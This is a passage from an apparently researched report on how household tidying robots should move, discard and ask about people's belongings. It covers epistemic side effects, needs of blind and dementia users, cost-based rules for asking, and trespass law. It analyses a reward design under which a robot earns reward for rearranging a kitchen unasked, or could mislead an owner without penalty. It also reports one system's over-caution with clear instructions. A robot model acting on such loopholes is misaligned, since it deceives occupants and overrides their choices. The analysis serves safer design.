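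A robot can still discard a good deal without judging anyone's attachments. A household can list kinds of waste in advance, such as food scraps, used tissues and empty packaging. *RobotAgentBench*, the benchmark with a household memory, already includes tidying tasks in which the robot sorts waste into bins according to the household's rules. One example includes a snack wrapper and "paper waste". The wrapper is clearly waste, but Ines's crumpled receipt could pass for paper waste, so a cautious list would leave out paper with writing or printing on it.

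The desk-clearing robot that Wang and colleagues describe sent a message but threw away an empty juice bottle without waiting for a reply, so anyone who wanted the bottle could not have saved it by replying. That routine is fine for an empty juice bottle but would be much too weak for a receipt. Whether the robot should wait for a reply depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

The robot puts anything not on the list into the box, and the remaining burden is the time the owners spend sorting it. Dozier and colleagues' four participants got through 53 items in 15 minutes, about 17 seconds each, even though they found discarding hard. At that pace, a household would sort a week's box of 35 things in ten minutes.

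## Will the owner be able to find it afterwards?

Ines can retrieve her receipt from the holding box only if she knows it is there. If nobody has told her, she thinks it is still on the table. On Saturday, an hour before the shop closes, she finds the table bare and starts searching her coat pockets and the kitchen bin. The receipt is undamaged and anyone could put it back in seconds, but the move may still cost her the refund because it made her belief about where the receipt was false.

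Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) named this kind of harm in *Epistemic Side Effects*. An epistemic side effect changes what people know or believe. Klassen and colleagues point out that earlier research had dealt largely with physical side effects, such as broken vases.

### False beliefs, ignorance and unwelcome truths

A robot can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that people misread, or by moving or changing things while nobody is looking. A robot that tidies while everyone is out risks creating a false belief in this third way almost every time it moves something.

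Moving an object can also leave its owner ignorant of where it is. Once Ines sees the bare table, she no longer believes the receipt is there, but she has no idea where it went. The false belief was arguably worse, because while she held it she had no reason to look, and she lost days when she could have searched without hurrying.

Even a true belief can do harm, as when someone hears about their own surprise party or a visitor reads Tom's bill in the hall.

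In a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect what is in another person's head. People can see a broken vase and react to it, but a robot that has misled Ines gets no sign of it until she opens the wrong drawer.

### A reward that counts the person's search

Klassen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When the robot finishes its task, it receives an extra term:

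total reward = own reward + w × average of V(seen; final state)

V is the reward a person can expect to collect from then on. If each action has a reward of −1 and fetching a plate takes nine actions, V is −9. What the person has seen determines where they will look, and the final state determines whether the plate is there. The robot does not know what the person will want, so it averages V over the possibilities. The weight w sets how much the person's effort counts relative to the robot's.

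This reward also pays the robot for making things better than it found them. Say Maya opens the left cupboard for tea, then walks to a far shelf for a mug, twelve steps in all. If the robot moves the mugs in beside the tea, she will see them when she opens the door and need only eight. The robot would earn reward for reorganizing her kitchen, although nobody asked it to. To prevent this, Klassen and colleagues suggest replacing the average with

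min(average of V(seen; final state), average of V(nothing; starting state))

The reward is now capped at the value of the starting state. Moving the mugs doesn't raise the reward, because the smaller of −8 and −12 is −12, which the robot would have got by leaving them alone. Moving them somewhere Maya needs fifteen steps to get them still lowers the reward.

However, the cap applies to the average, not to each possibility. If a new arrangement saves four steps when Maya wants tea but adds four when she wants coffee, and she is equally likely to want either, the average stays the same and the robot loses nothing by making the change.

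### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the uncapped reward in a simulated kitchen, a small grid with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. The corner cupboard holds cooking utensils and the right-hand one holds dishes. The robot needs both to prepare a meal, and can then leave them in either cupboard. Afterwards, a person comes in looking for either the dishes or the utensils, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The person could not watch the robot and cannot see through closed doors.

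The table shows how many extra actions the person needed because of what the robot had done. If the first cupboard is wrong, the person tries the other one in experiments A and B but gives up in experiment C.

| What the robot's reward included | Where it left things | A: wants dishes | B: wants utensils | C: wants dishes, checks one cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | All in the corner cupboard | 7 | 0 | Never finishes |
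| The person's effort, as if they could see everything | All in the right-hand cupboard | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person's effort, given what they can see | Each in its original cupboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot with the plain reward used the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot with the proposed reward lost 4 points for the extra time it took to put each thing back.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on w, the weight given to the person's effort. With everything in the corner cupboard, the person loses seven actions half the time, or 3.5 on average. If the person's effort counted the same as the robot's, the robot would leave everything in the corner, because the 4 it saved itself would outweigh the person's loss of 3.5. Klassen and colleagues set w to 4.01, which raises the loss to about 14. Somebody has to choose w, and a high value seems right for a home, where a person's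 time matters more than a robot's.

The robot that assumed the person could see everything moved the utensils to the right-hand cupboard, where they would be closer to hand for someone who knew they were there. A person who didn't know went to the corner first and lost only one action, but the loss would have been total if the person in C had wanted the utensils. A robot that reorganizes a kitchen to be "more efficient" makes the same mistake when it doesn't account for its owner having to learn the new arrangement.

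Two further experiments tested hazards unrelated to storage. In one, a robot taking the shortest path knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the person slipped. In the other, a cupboard door left open revealed expired food, and the person ate it. Only the robot with the proposed reward walked around the sign and closed the door.

### What the method leaves out

These demonstrations use a tiny grid and one person, who acts only after the robot has left. The researchers wrote the person's possible plans by hand. In Maya's home, the robot would have to work out where each of four people looks for each thing, which Klassen and colleagues call an important challenge. The preference models described earlier might help, since people are fairly likely to look for a thing where they would have put it.

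The reward has no direct penalty for giving a person false beliefs either. The robot loses reward only if the belief makes the person's task harder. If its model predicts that Ines will never look for the receipt, the robot can mislead her without losing reward. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that some people consider a false belief bad in itself.

*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, a follow-up by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, makes such preferences explicit in the planner. The planner can move an object from the living room to the kitchen with a preference that the others know the new location, or that Bob knows it and Alice does not. Tom might well want the second kind of preference applied to his letter.

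They tested the planner on existing puzzles in which characters walk around and share secrets. In one puzzle with eight characters, the plan took seven steps to reach the goal alone and 32 when it was also meant to give everyone true beliefs. The puzzles have little in common with tidying a kitchen, but the extra steps suggest that keeping a whole household informed can take a lot of extra work.

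### Blind people and fixed places

A sighted person can usually find a mug in the wrong cupboard within seconds, but a blind person may need much longer. For *Assistive technology use in domestic activities by people who are blind* (2023), Turkstra, Bhatia and colleagues interviewed 16 legally or completely blind adults, 14 of whom lived with a sighted spouse. One, who cooks all the family's meals, said that when the spouse accidentally moves something, "it takes me a really long time to find it". The researchers concluded that misplaced objects cause trouble in nearly every household task and that no widely adopted tool solves the problem. They recruited through two local organizations for blind people, so the participants may be more active and better supported than most blind people.

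Another participant puts each complete outfit on a single hanger when it comes out of the wash, to know which clothes go together. A robot that hung the shirts and trousers in separate groups would not lose any clothes, but it would erase that information. Regrouping Leo's bricks by colour would cause the same kind of loss.

An owner who is wrong about where something is may use the wrong item without searching. Vision Australia's *Make moving less stressful for people who are blind* (2025) gives the example of someone who pours pepper on their chips instead of salt because the two are in the wrong places. The same mistake with two bottles of tablets could be dangerous.

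Rearranging a blind person's home without telling them can also come across as deeply disrespectful. In Special View's *How to adapt a home for the visually impaired*, Alyona Zirko, who lost her sight at university, describes families who do this. Her first rule is never to move things without asking.

The advice in *Ask Miss Whozit*, a National Federation of the Blind column, is less strict. A reader asked what she could fairly expect of relatives whose clutter left her bruised. The columnist replied that there was a lot of "negotiating territory" between having every object returned to its exact location and letting her family make her miserable.

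Blind people have much to gain from household robots, so keeping robots out of their homes would be a poor solution. In interviews for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), people with visual impairments found floors harder to clean than most other things and valued robot vacuums for that reason. Unlike a tidying robot, though, a vacuum doesn't move belongings such as the salt to a new place.

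### Dementia and missing things

People with dementia may lose track of things even when no robot has moved them, and some conclude that a thief has been in the house. *Delusions in Patients with Dementia with Lewy Bodies and the Associated Factors* (Tzeng, Tsai and colleagues, 2018) reports this belief in 35.3% of 207 outpatients with this common form of dementia. *Case Report* (Ishimaru, Kanemoto and colleagues, 2022) describes an 88-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who believed that a neighbour had stolen her wallet. She sometimes put it in unusual places herself for safekeeping, such as under the bed.

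*Are clinical delusions adaptive?* suggests that believing a missing wallet was stolen brings some short-term relief because it explains why the wallet can't be found. Reasoned argument rarely changes the belief, and people who hold it often accuse their caregivers.

None of these studies involved a robot, and they do not show that moving a person's things brings on such delusions. But if a robot put the wallet in a drawer, the owner would have one more disappearance to explain, and the family's usual reassurance that nobody has touched the wallet would be untrue.

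### Putting things back exactly

The surest way to help owners find their things is to put each one back where it was, so that they aren't left with a false belief about where it is. *Robocasa-Mem* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to move a cup aside, clean the stain under it, put the cleaning tool away and return the cup. The best of five programs completed the whole task in 70% of 50 test scenes. When it reached the step of returning the cup, it chose the right spot 83% of the time, compared with 72% for a similar program without an explicit memory of where things had been.

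So about one cup in six still ended up in the wrong place, even though the researchers had trained the programs for this task. A sighted person would hardly notice a cup twenty centimetres from its usual spot, but a blind person might knock it over while reaching for something else.

When a robot has to move an object, the kitchen experiments suggest putting it where its owner would look first, even if another shelf is more convenient.

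### Telling people

Deafblind Techie's *Orientation and Safety at Home* (2026), a guide by someone who is deafblind, recommends keeping everyday items in consistent places and having relatives give warning if they have to move something temporarily. A robot could give warnings too, but if it moves forty things a day and reports all of them, people will stop reading the reports.

A simple way to decide whether to notify the owner is to multiply the chance that they will look in the wrong place by the time they would lose. If the robot puts a clean mug in its usual cupboard, there may be a 10% chance that Ines loses ten seconds, an expected loss of one second. If it puts her receipt in the holding box, a 90% chance of losing twenty minutes gives an expected loss of eighteen minutes. A notice that takes five seconds to read is worthwhile for the receipt but not for the mug.

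To apply the filter, the robot needs to know who already knows about the move. Psychologists test this ability in children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child has to predict where Sally will look. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) handled similar scenes by combining camera views to track where each person last saw an object. The planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) keeps separate records of what the robot and the person believe, and takes into account whether the person was present when something changed. It can also plan for the robot to tell the person about the change or for the person to ask.

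The right form of notice also depends on the person. If the robot left a slip of paper on the table where the receipt used to be, Ines would see it when she looked for the receipt. An app may be the wrong choice for a blind occupant, because participants in Turkstra and colleagues' study turned to digital tools only after their own senses and tactile aids had failed. Telling the person aloud when they enter the room would probably work better. Someone with dementia may forget any notice within the hour, which is a strong reason to put that person's things back instead.

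### Labels and open shelves

All of Turkstra and colleagues' participants used tactile labels, including raised dots, braille strips, rubber bands and pipe cleaners. With these, people can identify what is in a container without having to remember it. *I can see what's going on without being nosey…* (Campbell, Clark and colleagues, 2023), a study of 46 home tours, describes Susan, a 57-year-old with dementia who had labels on her cupboards. The labels were uncomfortable to see, but they helped her find things and eased her anxiety. Plain words may work better than pictures. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a review of research on dementia, describes a study in which signs with the word "toilet" and arrows guided people better than familiar pictures did.

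Removing cupboard doors is a more drastic way to show what is inside. In *Visual Accessibility through Open Shelving* (Bilau, Koo and colleagues, 2025), 11 older adults with mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia, prepared a 26-step recipe with closed cupboards and a similar one with open shelves. They walked less with the open shelves and tended to finish sooner, but only five liked the idea. Others disliked the dust and the look of the shelves, or did not want visitors to see their things.

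A robot makes labels more useful but also less reliable. It can read "salt" on a jar and learn where the salt goes without asking anyone. But a wrong label is worse than none, because people trust it. The robot may also mistake a label, such as a rubber band around a tin, for clutter and remove it.

### Answering "where is it?"

The robot can also make up for a move by telling people where things are. It only needs a reliable record to locate objects it moved itself, but it has to rely on what it has seen to locate objects the occupants moved.

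*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* found a clear but modest advantage for raw sightings over written summaries. Across 2,480 questions in ten simulated households, a list of the rooms where the robot had seen each object, most recent first, had the right room at the top 82% of the time and in the top three 95% of the time. Language models that used only their own summaries reached about 77% and 87% at best.

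Accuracy fell when an occupant became ill and stayed at home. On the first day, every method's first guess was the right room for only about a third of the objects whose usual places had changed. In a longer run with three households, the plain list's accuracy fell by 59 percentage points when the illness began but only 31 when it came back weeks later, because the old sightings were still on the list. The summaries, which recorded where things had gone but never that anybody was ill, did about as badly both times.

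*Learning to Live* (2026) describes a real robot with a memory built from 24 hours of video in an office building. The robot answers questions from timestamped records and goes back to the images when necessary. In a home, a memory like that would also contain what the occupants did that day.

A newly arrived robot has no record of where things have been seen, so it can only guess where they are. Chikhalikar, Ravankar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies*, had a robot learn where objects tend to be by touring a laboratory furnished as a home. Between rounds, they rearranged the objects according to fixed probabilities. After 62 rounds, the robot found things in 43 seconds on average, compared with 85 seconds for a program that always went to the most likely place and 49 for a person steering the robot. The robot needed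 seven rounds to become confident about the toothbrush and about 50 for the cup.

*When to Personalize Household Object Search* explains why objects differ so much. Its researchers asked 200 people in which rooms they keep 15 everyday objects and how fixed those places are, from 1 (random) to 5 (always the same). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets averaged at least 4.3. Mugs fell in the middle, and chargers were among the objects at 3.8 or below. The researchers' program, PerSim, mixes general custom with a guess based on the resident's personality, which it gets from a ten-question test:

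prediction = α × personal guess + (1 − α) × general custom

α = (4.3 − fixedness) / 0.5, kept between 0 and 1

An object with a fixedness of 4.2 therefore gets an α of 0.2, and the prediction relies mostly on custom. The table shows how often each source alone predicted the right room.

| Type of object | General custom | Personal guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, such as toothbrushes | 78% | 78% |
| In between, such as mugs | 52% | 54% |
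| Variable, such as chargers | 48% | 61% |

The test data came from a language model that had been given the personality scores, so PerSim's apparently large gain for variable objects partly reflects information the researchers had put in. In blind comparisons of the two kinds of prediction, people preferred the personal one only 36% of the time for variable objects, excluding ties, and 28% for fixed ones. In simulated searches, the mixture reduced the effort by about 8%.

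The fixedness ratings may be more useful than the personality test. If the robot puts a stray toothbrush in the bathroom, the owner will probably find it without being told. A charger could be in any of several rooms, so the owner is much less likely to guess where it went, and the robot should tell them or put it back where they had it.

Any answer the robot gives can create a false belief, because someone may have moved the charger since the robot last saw it. The robot can say, "It was on the hall shelf at four o'clock yesterday." That remains true even if Leo has since taken the charger upstairs, and Maya can use the time to judge how likely it is to still be there.

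## When should the robot ask first?

If the robot throws out Ines's receipt, telling her afterwards where it went doesn't help her. The robot could prevent the loss by asking first, but a robot that asked before every move could easily take up more of people's time than it saves, so it needs a rule for deciding which questions are worth the interruption.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

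Let p be the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, C the cost of that mistake and A the cost of asking. Acting on the guess costs p × C on average, and asking costs A. The robot should therefore ask when

p × C > A, which is the same as p > A / C

Suppose a question takes half a minute to answer. If an owner would spend two minutes searching for an item in the wrong drawer, the robot may put it away without asking when its chance of error is at most 0.5 / 2 = 25%. If a wrongly binned document takes 200 minutes to replace, the limit is 0.5 / 200 = 0.25%. A robot that is 95% sure of each move should put the document in the drawer without asking, but ask before binning it.

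Besides moving an object or asking first, the robot can leave it alone. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out this three-way choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read e-mails and helped users put meetings in their calendars. LookOut opened the calendar, asked or did nothing, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted help.

For a tidying robot, leaving a thing costs nothing if it was in the right place. If it should have been moved, say that leaving it costs one minute, because somebody else has to put it away. When the move is right with probability q, acting costs (1 − q) × C on average, asking costs 0.5 and leaving costs q × 1. The cheapest choice is then:

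| Move | Leave it if q is | Ask if q is | Act if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a drawer (a mistake costs 2 minutes) | below 50% | 50% to 75% | above 75% |
| Into the bin (a mistake costs 200 minutes) | below 50% | 50% to 99.75% | above 99.75% |

If leaving a thing out wastes less than half a minute of people's time, asking is never the option that wastes the least, and the robot should leave anything it is unsure about where it is. That is probably true of a receipt that lies on the table for one evening. But if people lose six seconds every day moving the receipt aside, asking can save time overall after five days.

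People may reason in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when even their best available action risks turning out much worse than the one they would choose if they knew everything.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule works only if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 90%, it is right 90% of the time. Suppose it is 99.8% sure that each of a set of papers is rubbish, but only 98% of them are. It would bin them without asking, which would lose the owner an average of 0.02 × 200 = 4 minutes per paper, eight times as much as asking would.

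A limit of 0.25% is also very hard to check. Someone would need to see about 1,200 decisions in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the limit. No household will supply that many documents, so the robot should not bin a document on its own judgement, however sure it seems.

The rule also assumes that the person's answer is correct. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, drop this assumption for a robot that has failed to pick something up and must work out why. They assign a penalty of 1 to acting on the right diagnosis, 11 to acting on a wrong one and 3 to asking a question. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. The average penalty is 7.0 for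 acting and 5.4 for asking when that chance is 40%, and 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking when it is 80%.

Asking is less useful when the answer may be wrong. If the robot asks Maya about Ines's receipt and Maya is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 0.5 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.5 minutes. If the robot could only ask Maya or bin the receipt, it could bin it with up to a 5% chance of error, because asking her would be hardly safer. It should instead ask Ines or leave the receipt where it is. Even if Maya were always right about receipts, she would not be entitled to give this one away, so the robot must first establish who may answer.

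Finally, the rule measures every loss in minutes. No number of minutes would make up for losing the mug that Ines's grandmother drank from, so a household might forbid the robot to discard such things instead of assigning them a value in minutes.

Current evidence on calibration is discouraging, at least for small models. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models on simulated failures and found that their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. For every failed grasp, one model gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 and another gave 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". In three of the six combinations of model and failure type they examined, models chose "cannot be determined" 78% to 100% of the time when it was listed last, but only 0% to 6% of the time when it was listed first.

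The models also did not adjust to the penalty for asking a question. Three of them produced a question every time as the penalty rose from 1 to 10, although asking was no longer worthwhile above about 5. Another did so in fewer than a third of cases even when the penalty was low. Larger models may do better, but Pathak and Krishna reasonably conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on a robot's measured accuracy, not on its model's stated confidence.

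### Asking when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind that doesn't need the language model's confidence to be calibrated. The model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option's score is the probability that the model would choose it in a multiple-choice question.

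The program keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff. To set the cutoff, Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction, the statistical method COIN uses to list possible owners. They collected 400 example situations, labelled the correct option in each and noted its score. For a target success rate of 85%, they chose a cutoff that about 85% of those scores reached, with a small adjustment for chance.

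Suppose the cutoff is 0.2. For Tom's post, the model gives the hall tray 0.5, his desk 0.35 and every other place less than 0.2. Two places are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one Tom wants. If only the tray had been above it, the robot would have put the post there without asking.

The guarantee is

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate that the user accepts, here 15%. It holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because a worse model leads to a lower cutoff, and the robot then keeps more options and asks more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured some letters of the multiple-choice question over others, KnowNo asked in 86% of cases to reach the same target that it reached with a better model by asking in 67%.

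The 67% comes from a test with a real robot that put things from an office kitchen counter into drawers or into bins for recycling, compost and landfill. It chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it could not ask. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In another test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods to suit a simulated person's tastes. It needed help at least once in 92% of the trials, so someone would have to stay nearby.

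The guarantee doesn't cover failed grips, objects the camera misidentifies, or wrong answers from people. It also requires new situations to resemble the 400 examples. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect examples in the home where it will work, but at half a minute each, 400 answers would take Maya's household more than three hours.

For tidying, the most serious gap is that KnowNo's guarantee is an average over all situations. If 90 of a robot's 100 moves involve mugs and ten involve documents, it can get every mug right and every document wrong and still exceed its 85% target. KnowNo uses one error rate for everything, just as Tan and colleagues' ownership program used one threshold, so the robot asks no more readily before throwing something away than before putting it in a drawer.

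### Letting the cost set the threshold

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) replaces the single error rate with a table of costs. The program estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then executes, asks about or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected cost. The table assigns a cost of 1 to asking about a clear instruction, 5 to executing an ambiguous one and 20 to executing an unsafe one. If an instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the program executes it only when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6. If it can only be clear or unsafe, that probability must be above 18/19.

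A language model classifies the instruction ten times and scores how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions then combines the classifications and scores to estimate the probabilities. Derner tested the program on other household instructions, some from *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, and on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot. The table gives the average cost per instruction over six versions of three small current models.

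| Method | Household | Factory and delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether to execute, ask or refuse | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| The same, with the costs stated in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| A conformal rule like KnowNo's | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Stating the costs in the prompt helps, but using them in a calculation outside the model helps more. Derner argues that a conformal guarantee no longer holds when the domain changes. In this test, however, the conformal rule did as well as CATWAY on the two new kinds of robot, so the cost table has a clear advantage only for household instructions.

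CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted user answered its question with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." Its true error rate could still be about 2%, which is much too high for documents. Its caution also made it less useful, since it executed 72% of the clear household instructions without asking, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. The test used only written instructions and scene descriptions, so no robot had to recognise anything.

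This scheme classes an instruction as unsafe if the person giving it isn't authorised to give it. A designer could therefore class Maya's order to bin Ines's receipt as unsafe, provided the program could identify the receipt's owner.

### Choosing a question worth asking

When a robot does ask, one good question can make several others unnecessary. In the earlier example of Maya's e-reader, two rules fitted everything she had shown the robot, one for electronics and one for things to read. Her answer to "Do e-readers go with your books?" would show which rule to follow.

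*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) automates this for putting groceries in a fridge. A language model writes five candidate preferences that fit what the person did in two demonstrations, and the program makes a plan for each. If one plan would satisfy nearly all the candidates that are still likely, the program uses it without asking. Otherwise, the model writes 20 yes-or-no questions, two for each pair of candidates, and predicts how a user with each preference would answer. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain, updates the probabilities of the candidates and checks again whether one plan is good enough.

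When all five candidates are equally likely, a question yields 0.97 bits of information if it separates two from the other three, but only 0.72 if it separates one from the other four. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four candidates, but the program asked only 2.15 questions on average. It can stop early because it does not need to resolve differences between candidates that do not affect the groceries at hand.

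In 100 simulated tests, the program's final preference led to a correct plan 58% of the time, compared with 35% for a method that asked no questions. A language model that managed the questions itself reached 39% and asked more than three times as many questions as the program. Another language model supplied the answers, presumably based on clearer preferences than most people have. Wang and colleagues also assume that one of the five candidate preferences is right. If Maya's real preference is not among them, the questions can only help the program choose among wrong ones.

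Like the ownership program ActOwL, APRICOT doesn't consider how serious a mistake would be. In the earlier example, ActOwL asked about the umbrella (50% likely to be Tom's) before the passport (80%). If a mistake wastes two minutes for the umbrella and 200 for the passport, the expected loss is 1 minute for the umbrella and 40 for the passport, so the robot should ask about the passport first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. Its program asks only if the value of the answer, minus the burden of asking, is higher than the value of acting at once.

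The person also has to be able to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that users always answer correctly, and looks for questions that are both informative and easy to answer. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, the wording of the answer also mattered. One model used the answer correctly 79% of the time when the person named the cause in the words of the model's own list, but only 54% when the person described it in everyday language.

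### During the work or afterwards

*EgoAsk*, the smart-glasses system from September 2026, offers the best evidence on when people want to be asked. Eighteen participants tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. In one round, they chose what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked a batch of questions after they had finished and moved away from the table. In the third, the glasses asked questions while participants were handling the objects. Both rounds with questions sought the same information, with at most three questions per object.

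After each round, participants rated it from 1 to 7, where a higher number means a greater burden.

| Measure | No questions | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot did not know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
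| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly. Both kinds of question clearly reduced the effort of working out what the robot still needed to know, and one participant realised only when asked that the robot might need to know what the laptop was for. People had to recall more when the questions came afterwards, though this result rests on one questionnaire item. The differences in interruption could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest that some were real. One participant was already handling later objects while the glasses were still asking about the first. Another noticed pauses too, but said that answering was easy with "the thing … right in my hand".

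The participants were 19 to 33 years old, the objects were not their own, and each round was short. The participants did the tidying instead of the robot, so the study shows how people like to teach a robot, which may differ from how they like to be asked for permission. The researchers also did not check whether the robot had learned the right things.

The system scores each possible question from 0 to 2 on how relevant it is to what the person is doing, and from 0 to 2 on how useful the answer would be later. It multiplies the two scores to choose a question, and waits if every result is 0. A household robot would also need to consider how bad a mistake would be. Otherwise it might ask about the coffee mug in Ines's hand and never about the receipt beside it, even if a mistake with the receipt would be worse.

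Asking questions in a batch can also save time, which the ratings don't show. Suppose each question takes 30 seconds, 25 for being interrupted and getting back to work and five for answering. Ten questions in one batch then take 75 seconds instead of 300, or 7.5 seconds each. With questions this quick, the robot should ask about a drawer when its chance of error is above about 6%, rather than 25%, so it can ask about more things while bothering people less. It could show a photograph of each thing in the place where it was found, so that people don't have to remember. Batches suit questions that can wait until evening, including those about most things on a cluttered table.

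If the robot can't postpone its questions, it can space them out. The program in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) heavily penalizes interrupting just after it has asked something, then steadily reduces the penalty as time passes. Another approach is to limit the number of questions per day. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, gave simulated robots a limited number of questions and followed them over several days. Robots that had learned when to ask did well with fewer questions than those whose language models decided from a prompt, and the robots that asked most were not the most efficient.

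He and colleagues measure efficiency as accuracy divided by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60, while one that is right 80% of the time but asks a question at every other step scores 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53. That ranking may be sensible for fetching cups, but the same measure would reward a robot for guessing about documents. They also studied only one user at a time, so nobody had to answer questions about another person's things.

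### Standing permissions

The robot can avoid many questions by asking for permission that covers future cases. If Ines takes a minute to agree that it may always put her empty mugs in the dishwasher, and it does so a hundred times, she has spent 0.6 seconds per mug on the question.

A broad permission to discard things is riskier. If one receipt in a hundred matters and losing it costs 200 minutes, permission to bin all receipts costs Ines two minutes per receipt on average, four times as much as a separate question about each. She could limit the permission to receipts from the supermarket, which she never needs. The robot would then store something like

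```
allow discard: supermarket receipts owned by Ines
given by: Ines    expires: 31 August
```

The robot can easily misjudge the scope of a permission. If Ines says "yes, throw it away" about one receipt, she has not agreed to have the next one thrown away. *EgoAsk* recommends that a system check whether an answer describes a single occasion or a lasting habit, and that it let people inspect, change and delete what it has stored. One participant complained that the robot had only said it would remember: "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." The robot should therefore repeat the permission with its limits, for instance "I'll throw away your supermarket receipts until the end of August, but no others."

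### Habitual approval

A robot that asks often and is nearly always right may teach people to say yes without looking. Suppose it is wrong about 2% of the papers it proposes to bin. While Ines reads each question carefully, she catches nine mistakes out of ten and loses an average of 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 200 = 0.9 minutes per paper. If after some months she catches only half, the average rises to 2.5 minutes, even though the robot is no less accurate and she still approves everything it throws away. These numbers are invented, and the studies above did not run long enough to measure how quickly people stop paying attention.

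The cost rule helps here by removing questions about drawers and mugs, so the remaining questions are more likely to deserve attention. The wording probably matters too. Ines can answer "Shall I throw this away?" with a quick yes, but she has to look at the receipt to answer "Where should this go?" Robots may not ask open questions like the second one on their own. The two models that Pathak and Krishna studied most closely never asked an open question such as "what went wrong?", and mostly asked people to confirm a cause the model already favoured. A designer could require an open question and a photograph before the robot puts anything in the bin.

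### When the owner is away

If Ines is at work, a message may take up much more than half a minute of her time. Horvitz makes the same point about software, that needless interruptions are worse the more absorbed people are in something else. If a message makes her lose five minutes of concentration, a question about a drawer is never worth sending. It is usually better to leave the receipt on the table for the afternoon and include it in the evening's batch.

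Ines might not reply. LookOut waited for an answer, and waited longer if the user was likely to want its help. If none came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without opening the calendar. A tidying robot should likewise leave the thing alone if nobody answers, or put it in the holding box if somebody needs the space. Horvitz also recommends doing less but doing it correctly. A robot that can't contact Tom could stack his post at his end of the table, without sorting it or putting any of it away.

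Sometimes leaving a thing where it is can do more harm than moving it. If a glass has tipped over and water is running towards Tom's letter, the robot should move the letter to a dry shelf at once and tell him afterwards, because waiting could ruin the letter and an unnecessary move would waste only a few seconds of his time. Occupants who will be away for a week or more could each name someone to answer for them and say what that person may decide. For example, Tom might let Maya decide where to keep his post, but not which of it to throw away.

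## What do the law and the working rules of human cleaners require?

Ines has legal rights over her mug even if her household has not agreed on any rules for its robot, such as asking before it throws anything away. In England and the United States, these rights come mainly from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The cases are about people who interfered with horses, hats and jewellery, so applying them to a robot takes some guesswork.

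### Moving, hiding and binning a mug

Trespass to chattels means interfering directly with a movable thing (a "chattel") in someone else's possession. The English case *Kirk v Gregory* (1876) involved conduct close to a tidying robot's. After a man died at home, a relative moved his jewellery to another room to keep it safe, and somebody stole it from there. The court held her liable, for a nominal sum, because she couldn't show that moving it had been reasonably necessary. A robot that lifted Tom's letter away from spilled water would pass that test.

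American courts generally require more. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the owner must show that the interference harmed the thing or took away its use for a substantial time. Moving the mug along the table would not meet this test. It is unlikely to lead to liability in England either, because people who share a table implicitly accept that the others will move things on it.

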